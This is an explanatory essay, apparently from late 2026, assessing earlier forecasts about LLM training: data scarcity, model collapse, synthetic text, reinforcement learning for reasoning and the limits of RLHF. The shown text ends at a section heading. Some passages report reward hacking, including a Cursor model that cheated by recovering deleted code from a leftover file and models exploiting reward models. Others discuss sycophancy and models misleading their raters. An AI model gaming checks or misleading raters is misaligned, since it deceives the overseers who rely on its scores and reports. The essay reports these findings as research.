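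With the usual methods, making more passes over the text or adding parameters soon made the model worse. A 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With higher weight decay, larger models were consistently better again.

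The researchers gained more from ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Models that start from different random parameters learn different patterns from the same text, so their averaged predictions are better than those of one large model. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text. The researchers estimated that this figure would rise to 5.17 if both the ensemble and the models in it could be of unlimited size.

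An ensemble takes more computation to run than a single model because every member must process every request. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text written by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement. They also tested ensembling on Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which they trained further in mathematics. An ensemble that used four billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6 per cent on three tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 per cent.

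These experiments are good evidence that the standard recipe of 2022 wasted text, which was sensible while text was plentiful. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 180,000 times as much text as the main experiment used, and nobody has published a test of the method near that scale. A fivefold saving also doesn't last long, as Patel's sceptic said of one-off improvements. If training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, it would cover less than two years of growth.

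### Does training on model output ruin models?

Developers who run short of human text can train on text written by models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), first circulated in 2023, that training on such text could ruin a model, an effect they called model collapse.

Model collapse happens even if a model copies the frequencies in its training text perfectly. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 sentences that people write. If the model writes 10,000 sentences, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact. A second model trained only on those sentences cannot learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain. Rare facts and unusual phrases disappear first, and eventually the models produce only a few common patterns. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh,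 Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that in a simple version of this process, a word lasts for a time roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole set, trained the next model on that replacement and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained on real articles scored 34. Training on generated text alone made later models 20 to 28 points worse. The ninth-generation model, given a passage about medieval church towers, produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

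In a second version of the experiment, the researchers kept a random tenth of the original articles in every generation, and performance fell only slightly. They warned about "indiscriminate" use of generated text. Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* included a similar condition, reporting that the practice could be disastrous if it continued unchecked.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't throw away their old text when new text arrives. They trained series of small models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on short children's stories. In one series, each new model learned only from stories written by the previous model, and the loss rose with every generation. In the other, the researchers added each model's stories to all the earlier ones, including the originals, and the loss stayed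 level or fell. The larger training set doesn't fully explain the difference, because models in the first series still got worse, though more slowly, when given equally large sets of purely generated stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original "real" stories, so these experiments used no human text.

The researchers then used a simple statistical model, linear regression, to show why keeping the old data helps. Every generation of synthetic data contains some random error. If each generation replaces the last, the errors add up, and after ten generations the total error is ten times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the tenth generation supplies only a tenth of the training set. Its contribution to the squared error is therefore a hundredth of what it would have been. The total after n generations is:

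1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten generations this comes to 1.55, and it cannot exceed 1.64. The damage is limited, but a developer with the choice would still prefer new human text. When the researchers repeated the experiment with images of faces, accumulating the data slowed the loss of quality without stopping it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Some theorists remain more pessimistic. *Position* (2025), which disputes that collapse is inevitable, quotes one group's view that it "generally persists even when mixing real and synthetic data". The disagreement is partly over what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only error that keeps growing, whereas others include any lasting harm.

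Shumailov and colleagues were right about the mechanism, and their experiment is a good reason to keep old data. They wrote only that training new models "may become increasingly difficult" without older or human data, which is too vague to score. AI text on the web had not ruined the next generation of models by December 2026, though many readers had concluded from the paper that it would.

### How developers use synthetic text

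Developers mostly avoid the conditions that cause collapse by keeping human text in the mixture, controlling what their models write and discarding the worst output. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, distinguishes two ways of making synthetic text. A large model can write new documents from its own knowledge, or a smaller and cheaper one can rephrase existing web pages, for example by turning a rambling article into questions and answers. The rephrased text takes its facts from the pages, so it is as varied as the web.

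Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared these approaches in more than 1,000 models of up to three billion parameters. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Training on newly written "textbooks" alone was clearly worse, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. The researchers saw no such patterns with rephrased text, although they tested only one generation of synthetic text. A stronger model didn't necessarily write better training data than one with about eight billion parameters.

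The benefit may shrink for larger models. Kang and colleagues saw signs of this, and Qin and colleagues predicted that paraphrasing would not help models with about seven billion parameters or more. Their paraphrases came from a fairly weak model, which may have made the method look worse than it is.

Developers are using synthetic text on a large scale regardless. DatologyAI generated more than eight trillion tokens for Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). That is more than half the size of DeepSeek-V3's training set. About 6.5 trillion of the tokens were rephrased web text, and most of the others were multilingual text and code. The Russian technology company Yandex trains on rewritten web pages, corrected solutions to existing problems, and problems and solutions written from scratch, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*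 (2026). *Motif 3* (2026) lists synthetic questions and answers in a training set of 12.5 trillion tokens.

Filtering synthetic text matters as much as generating it, and the original collapse experiment had no process like the ones developers now use. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a South Korean model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, describes a typical example. The developers generate reasoning problems from selected source documents, and explanatory text from a list of topics. They then score the text's quality with simple rules and trained models, remove duplicates, and set the balance between subjects. Finally, they rate the material's difficulty so that they can order it for training.

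Some developers have dropped ordinary web text altogether. *It's All Training* (2026) reports small models trained entirely on synthetic text derived from trusted sources such as Wikipedia. These models scored higher on a test of factual accuracy than other models of their size, despite being trained on 10 to 140 times fewer tokens. When asked about people and things its sources didn't cover, one of them declined to answer 67 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a similar web-trained model.

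Even here, the facts came from people. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the same point about a method that writes new documents from a fixed collection. The method spells out connections between the documents but adds no new information, and the paper still predicts that the largest future models will be short of data. Synthetic text of this kind helps models learn more from human writing but doesn't replace it. Its effects also seem to combine with those of ensembling. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rephrased text lowered the best loss that ensembles could reach, but text that a model wrote without a source did not.

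### Sutskever's "peak data"

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told a large AI conference that the field had reached "peak data". He said that "we have but one internet", compared its text to a fossil fuel and said "now we've run out", as quoted in Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. The month before, he had told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had levelled off. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* called this remark "a big deal" because Sutskever had done so much to promote scaling.

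The claim that "we've run out" was wrong if taken literally, for the same reason as Musk's similar claim a month later. Sutskever's forecast that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" is too vague to score. Developers still pre-train on tens of trillions of tokens, but that text now includes a lot of synthetic material.

He still expected progress to continue, but through agents and synthetic data rather than more web text, and he was largely right. Ten days after the talk, Willison (2024) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who acknowledged that larger models had been gaining less on hard tests. Clark called the "wall" false in a broader sense, because the techniques behind OpenAI's new o3 model also used computation after training, while the model worked on an answer.

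Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 separates the effect of these techniques from that of the supply of text, because both models were built from the same pre-trained model and therefore the same pre-training text. DeepSeek reported that V3 solved 39.2 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems and R1 solved 79.8 per cent. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning with answers that a program could check, which is close to what Patel's believer had hoped for. The sceptic had complained that nobody had used reinforcement learning to raise a model's underlying abilities. It is debatable whether R1 gained new abilities or learned to use existing ones more reliably, but a score about twice as high is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress had to wait for more text.

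By November 2025, Sutskever had shifted to a different objection. He told Patel that the field was moving "from the age of scaling to the age of research", because models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A person learns to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of the text a model needs, and none of the methods above brings models close to that efficiency.

### Which assumption failed?

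The stock of text was much larger than assumed, but still far too small for the models in Patel's debate. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10³⁵ operations needs about 580 quadrillion tokens, so a 100,000-fold shortage implies a stock of about six trillion. With the later estimate of 300 trillion, which already allows for repetition, the shortage is still about 1,900-fold. Even if rephrasing made the text go ten times further and ensembling another five times, and both gains held for the largest models and multiplied together, developers would have only about a fortieth of the text they needed.

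The assumption that training methods would stay the same was also wrong, because developers now get more out of each token than they did in 2022. These improvements would only have delayed a halt by several years, so the sceptic was right that one-off efficiency gains cannot keep up with exponential growth.

The least accurate assumption was that only more text could produce a much better model. Models now write original research papers, which the sceptic thought would take about 200 million times as much computation as the largest known training run has used. nostalgebraist was right that the models of 2022 were trained on too little text for their size. Amodei's guess that data would not block progress has been right so far, and the prediction that a shortage would soon stop progress was wrong.

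Text could still limit progress in particular areas. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that data will be the true constraint in the long run and names medicine and languages other than English among the fields already short of it. A program can check a proof or run code more easily than it can check whether a diagnosis was right or a paragraph of Basque sounds natural.

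## Did training after pre-training stay a small final step?

In 2023 many researchers thought that a model acquired its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that post-training was a short final step that taught it to answer like an assistant. Computing budgets still reflected this view in December 2024, when post-training used only about 0.2 per cent of the chip-hours in DeepSeek-V3's official run. Within two years, some developers were using more computing power for post-training than for pre-training.

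### LIMA's thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) stated the 2023 view most clearly. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, which here means training a model to serve its users, only teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough for alignment.

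"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes how researchers made the model LIMA by training the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The questions covered many subjects, but the answers kept to the style of a helpful assistant.

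For each of 300 new prompts, crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with a rival model's and chose the better one, or neither. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, Claude's in 46 per cent, Google Bard's in 58 per cent, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 per cent. LIMA also beat a copy of LLaMA trained on 52,000 examples. In experiments with a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues found that better and more varied examples helped, while adding more of the same kind did little.

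These results were surprisingly good for so little training, but they show less than the hypothesis claims. "At least as good" includes ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer outright 57 per cent of the time. They were also judging which answer they liked, on requests such as planning a trip or giving parenting advice, and a model can do well at that without being able to solve hard problems. The essay *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* criticised the LIMA results for including no benchmark tests.

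More direct support came later in 2023 from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, which compared pre-trained models with their post-trained versions one token at a time. The two versions made nearly identical predictions at most positions, and the tokens where they differed were mostly stylistic. This is good evidence about models of that time, whose post-training was largely meant to teach a suitable tone and style. It could not show what would happen if a developer spent far more on post-training and rewarded correct answers.

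### Rewarding answers that a program can check

OpenAI gave the first prominent demonstration in September 2024 with o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with the company's existing model, GPT-4o. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American school students, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average and o1 solved 74 per cent. On a set of expert-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 51 per cent and o1 scored 77 per cent. People who compared answers to open-ended requests strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks.

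OpenAI reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more computation used to solve each problem. OpenAI didn't publish the training method and ran most tests with the maximum computation per problem, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gain came from training.

DeepSeek's account was much more useful. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described how they took the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 model and applied reinforcement learning directly, with no human examples of reasoning. They called the resulting model R1-Zero. Each training step worked like this:

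1. The model received 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic and wrote 16 answers to each. A template told it to reason first and then give its answer.
2. A program marked the answers. For mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and for code it ran a set of tests. An answer also earned credit for putting the reasoning and the result in the right places.
3. The program compared each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question. It subtracted the group's average reward and divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the answer's "advantage".
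4. The training procedure made the tokens in answers with a positive advantage slightly more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage slightly less likely. Limits on each update kept the model from changing too much at once.

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model can already solve some of the time.

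R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million answers. (The 39.2 per cent usually given for DeepSeek-V3 is for the version that had also been through ordinary post-training.) Taking the most common of 16 answers raised R1-Zero's score to 86.7 per cent. During training, the model's answers grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had rewarded only the result and the format.

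R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built the released model, R1, in several stages from the same pre-trained model. The table gives scores for R1-Zero and each stage of R1 on the AIME, IF-Eval (which tests how well a model follows instructions) and AlpacaEval (which tests which answers users would prefer).

| Training | AIME | Instructions | User preference |
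|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1: a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2: reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3: more examples, including general tasks | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, stage 4: reinforcement learning on all kinds of task | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The second stage, which trained on problems whose answers a program could check, added 15 points in mathematics and fewer than six in user preference. The last stage introduced reward models for general requests and added less than two points in mathematics and more than 25 in user preference. Post-training could still teach style, as it had in 2023, but it now had a much more powerful use in improving mathematical ability.

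### What more reinforcement learning buys

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 chip-hours, 20 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's post-training but only 3.75 per cent of the computing used for pre-training. That left a lot of room to increase it, but developers who wanted to do so needed to know what the extra computing would achieve.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours trying to find out. Most of their experiments trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

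success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the computing used for reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling the model approaches. M is the amount of computing needed for half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. With B = 2, about the value they found in one set of runs, three times M achieves 90 per cent of the possible gain and ten times M achieves 99 per cent, so more computing beyond that adds almost nothing.

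Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, and the next 50,000 followed it closely. They also found that the ceiling depends on the method. In one case, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. This suggests that pre-training still matters a great deal, since it determines how much the second stage can achieve. However, the curve applies to a fixed model and set of problems, and a developer who reaches the ceiling can change both.

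The philosopher Toby Ord was more pessimistic in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), which used the charts OpenAI had published for o1. A hundredfold increase in thinking time raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, but the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A similar chart for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, fitted this estimate. The score rose from 26 to 88 per cent as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

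Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pre-training. Earlier estimates suggested that 100 times more pre-training, roughly the step from one major GPT model to the next, improved performance as much as 1,000 times more thinking. A factor of 1,000 is three tenfold increases. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many for the same gain, it would take six, or a million times more computing.

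A plausible reason for such poor returns is that reinforcement learning gives a model much less information per token than pre-training does. In pre-training, a model can learn from every token. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the maximum at 16 bits of information per token early on, falling to a few bits once the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong grade provides at most one bit, even when the model has written 10,000 tokens to get it.

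Poor returns mattered little while reinforcement learning was cheap. If it costs 1 per cent as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only about 9 per cent. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. xAI published a chart in July 2025 suggesting that the two stages already cost the same for Grok 4. Ord thought the other leading developers were close behind, and that the industry "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

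Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord's figure of 10,000 rested on thin evidence, a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the x-axis numbers. Better methods can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as the algorithm behind R1, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was such a small part of the cost. Epoch AI also pointed out that long reasoning becomes cheaper over time. Reaching 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with an OpenAI model released in April 2025 and 5 million with one released that December, at about a third of the cost.

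Ord's arithmetic about the total cost is correct, and the cheap early gains could only happen once. His million-fold estimate is much weaker because it multiplies two rough conversion rates, and developers keep the data that would test it confidential. His pessimistic conclusion has not held up well. Tillman wrote in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (November 2026) that long reasoning, trained mainly with checkable rewards, had probably sped up AI progress, and that some models now keep improving when they think for longer than they ever did in training. This partly supports Ord, who had expected longer thinking to be the main route left. But he doubted that it would make models more intelligent, and a model that benefits from thinking for far longer than it did in training has surely learned something general. The gains also did not depend on ever larger runs. According to Radar Digital's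 *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, which is under a fifth of the usual estimate for Grok 4.

### How the computing moved

Developers had practical reasons to move computing into post-training. According to an estimate published in Transformer, even OpenAI would have had to tie up about half its chips for three months in 2025 to make its usual hundredfold jump in pre-training. Training an existing model to reason offered comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost.

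Small experiments suggest the shift also made sense in principle. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested ways to divide a fixed computing budget, stopping pre-training at different points and using the rest for reinforcement learning. When the budget was small, nearly all of it was best used for pre-training, because reinforcement learning achieved little with a weak model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent. These figures come from a model with only 20 million parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to frontier models, but developers shifted in the same direction.

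In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described pre-training as "highly" compute-intensive and post-training as only "moderately" so. Ten months later Nathan Lambert, who runs the research organisation Trillium Labs, wrote in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) that reinforcement learning now uses more computing than pre-training on balance. His example was Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The company pre-trained it on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then used about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore took at least 63 per cent of the chip-hours for the two stages. Its share of the arithmetic was probably smaller, because the model spent much of that time generating over 100 million trial answers, which leaves chips idle more often.

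The coding company Cursor is another example. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85 per cent of the computing for Composer 2.5 went on additional training and reinforcement learning, on top of an open-weight model from Moonshot. That figure mixes two kinds of training, because some of the additional training was more pre-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains how the company produces enough checkable tasks. In one method, a program removes a feature from working software, the model has to rebuild it, and the software's existing tests check the result. A program that checks answers is more reliable than a reward model, but it can still reward the wrong thing. The model sometimes cheated, for example by recovering part of the deleted code from a leftover file.

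Few other developers have published their split, and Lambert's general statement may not hold for every leading company. Industry analysts agree about the direction. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that leading developers were "laser focused" on expanding reinforcement learning, and credited it with the major gains of the preceding months. They had predicted this in June 2025. By November, Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, was comparing the situation to pre-training at the start of 2023, when it already required more resources than most researchers had.

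### Sharpening or new abilities?

One can still defend a version of the 2023 view that a pre-trained model already contains the ability to reason and later training only brings it out. Some of the best evidence comes from the first stage of R1's development, in which a few thousand examples raised the pre-trained model's AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0 per cent. That is about 70 per cent of R1-Zero's improvement over 5.3 million answers. Other researchers reported in 2025 that even smaller sets of examples could get a strong pre-trained model to reason at length.

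But someone has to produce those examples first. Lambert describes R1-Zero as the model DeepSeek used to seed R1's reasoning, so the few thousand examples probably passed on reasoning patterns already learned through reinforcement learning. The saving is similar to that from distillation.

Several studies in 2025 also found that reinforcement learning mostly "sharpens" a model, making it more reliable at producing answers it could already produce occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, it has an 81 per cent chance of at least one success in 16. Training that raised its success rate to 80 per cent would make it eight times as likely to succeed on the first attempt, but would raise pass@16 only from 81 to nearly 100 per cent. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining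 to Post-Training*, pass@16 stayed almost flat for the larger models during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly, as one would expect if the training was mainly sharpening them.

Guo and colleagues partly agreed. They concluded that pre-trained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and noted that DeepSeek-V3 had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could then select the best of what the model had learned to imitate.

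One reply is that the early experiments were too short. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a project that gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 16,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning and found solution strategies beyond those of the original model. Another reply, based on longer tasks, is Epoch AI's argument that reinforcement learning lets models do work they could not have done before with any amount of thinking time. Sharpening could have this effect when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish about one task in 38,000. If training raises that to 99 per cent, it will finish more than one in three, which is for any practical purpose a new ability, even though each step has only become more reliable.

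Newer models make the dispute harder to settle because developers now mix worked examples of reasoning into the training text before reinforcement learning begins. Lambert doubts that a purely pre-trained model with almost no reasoning ability still exists. If a newer model does well after a little post-training, some of its performance comes from material that developers would once have saved for that stage.

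*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to rescue the hypothesis by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that performs it well. Under this definition, the hypothesis is only that having a pre-trained model makes this program much shorter for many tasks. That is very likely true, but it doesn't imply that post-training will be cheap, because finding a short program can take an enormous amount of computing.

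### How much of the 2023 view was right?

Post-training did not stay the small final step that was expected. Its share of computing grew from a fraction of 1 per cent to more than half in at least one large model, and it produced some of the biggest gains in reasoning since 2023.

Zhou and colleagues made a narrower claim, which described the models of 2023 and didn't forecast future budgets. Their practical result, that 1,000 good examples can turn a strong pre-trained model into a decent assistant, was right for everyday requests. Their hypothesis was partly right, and its claim about knowledge has held up better than its claim about capabilities. On MMLU, which tests a lot of factual knowledge, o1 scored 90.8 per cent and GPT-4o 88.0, a much smaller gap than on the AIME. GPT-4o had little room to improve on MMLU, so the comparison is only suggestive. The mistake was to treat capabilities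 as something a model either has or lacks after pre-training, because success on hard problems depends mostly on how reliably the model can use them.

The post-training that grew so much also relied little on human judgement, unlike the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that people were arguing about in 2023. DeepSeek used programs to grade R1's reasoning because it found that large-scale reinforcement learning taught models to exploit reward models. For the same reason, it used preference-based reward models for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The 66,000 comparisons used to train its helpfulness reward model came from DeepSeek-V3's ratings. R1's success is therefore no evidence that RLHF could have grown in the same way.

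## Did human feedback break down as models grew more capable?

By 2023 several groups of researchers had warned that training models on human preferences, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), would go wrong. Some of the failures they described have since happened, including one that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of ChatGPT's main model within days. Even so, developers have mostly added other methods to RLHF rather than replacing it. Nobody can yet test whether it fails for AI far more capable than people.

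### How RLHF works

RLHF trains a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Comparisons are useful because judging is often easier than writing. Someone who can't write a good poem may still be able to pick the better of two.

In the usual method, the gap between two answers' scores determines how likely people are to prefer one to the other:

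chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 per cent. If A scores one point more, the chance is 73 per cent, and with three points more it is 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

The reward model learns only from the kind of answers that people compared, and its scores for other kinds can be badly wrong. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, noted that language models trained without any restraint often learn to write nonsense. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the version that existed before reinforcement learning:

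objective = average score − λ × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of the starting model, and is zero if nothing has changed. Always choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers from the starting model gives a KL divergence of 1.8, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. λ sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best compromise is to multiply the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/λ) and rescale the results to add up to one. With λ = 1, each extra point makes an answer 2.7 times as likely compared with the others.

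### Four warnings and a case for optimism

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, October 2022) warned that a reward model only approximates human judgement, so training a language model too hard to maximise the reward model's score will eventually make its answers worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

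Later that year, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that language models were prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Casper and colleagues summarised the finding by saying that sycophancy can get worse as models grow, and that RLHF does not cure it and sometimes amplifies it. They added that it was unclear how much of it RLHF causes.

OpenAI made the boldest claim in July 2023, when it announced a new research team. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) stated that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", and that current techniques such as RLHF would therefore not scale to superintelligence, by which OpenAI meant AI much more capable than human-level AI. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem and a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far.

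The survey by Casper and colleagues appeared the same month. They sorted dozens of problems by the stage of RLHF in which they arise, and then by whether researchers could hope to solve them. A "tractable" problem is one that better practice within RLHF could reasonably deal with, such as careless or unrepresentative raters. A "fundamental" one can be reduced, but overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They put four important problems in this group:

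- People cannot judge difficult work well. In one experiment, raters with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries that a model had written.
- Models can mislead the people who judge them, for example by sounding confident when they are wrong.
- A single reward model cannot represent a diverse society. In three well-known projects, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63 to 77 per cent of the time.
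- Strong optimisation of an imperfect reward leads to answers that score well without being good.

The survey acknowledges that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. It treats sycophancy as tractable when it results from biased raters, but as fundamental when it is an example of models misleading raters.

Optimists could point to how well RLHF was already working. When OpenAI tested InstructGPT in 2022, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. That December, Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, so people might supervise models that are better than they are at many tasks. His argument was about the next few years, but he also went on to co-lead the new team and co-write its announcement, which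 warned about superintelligence.

### What happens when a model optimises too hard

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know how good the answers really are, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and used the large model's scores for its answers as the "true" reward.

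The small models' scores kept climbing as training continued, while the true reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the true reward:

true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and log is the natural logarithm. The number a reflects the initial benefit of optimisation, and b reflects how quickly further optimisation erodes that benefit. True reward is measured in standard deviations of the true scores, with zero set at the starting model's average.

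Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5, which are made-up values that keep the arithmetic easy.

| d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | −0.32 |

The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), which is e, or about 2.7. At e times that distance, the gain has disappeared, and beyond it the model is worse than when it started. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so a developer who stops somewhat early or late loses little.

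One question from the experiments shows how choosing from more answers can lead to a worse one. A language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. It wrote many answers, and a small reward model picked the one it scored highest. From ten answers, it picked "A sponge". From a hundred, it picked one about a tornado, which it scored almost four times as high as the sponge, although the large model, whose scores were treated as the true ones, rated it well below average. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which the large model rated slightly above the sponge. Results for individual questions are noisy, and the large model's scores were imperfect too.

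Developers can postpone the peak by using a larger reward model, since larger ones had a lower b in the experiments. If b fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example above, the peak would rise from 1.36 to 1.79. Developers can also stop from time to time, collect fresh comparisons of the model's latest answers and train a new reward model. If a and b stayed the same each time and the distances added up, four rounds that each stopped at the peak would give four times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues expected this to work only up to some number of rounds. The KL penalty is popular, but in their tests it helped no more than stopping training early would have.

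Later work supports the basic pattern. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted this method too, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. A simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people, so their work cannot show what happens when people themselves are wrong. They called this its main limitation.

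### Do the gains from RLHF flatten?

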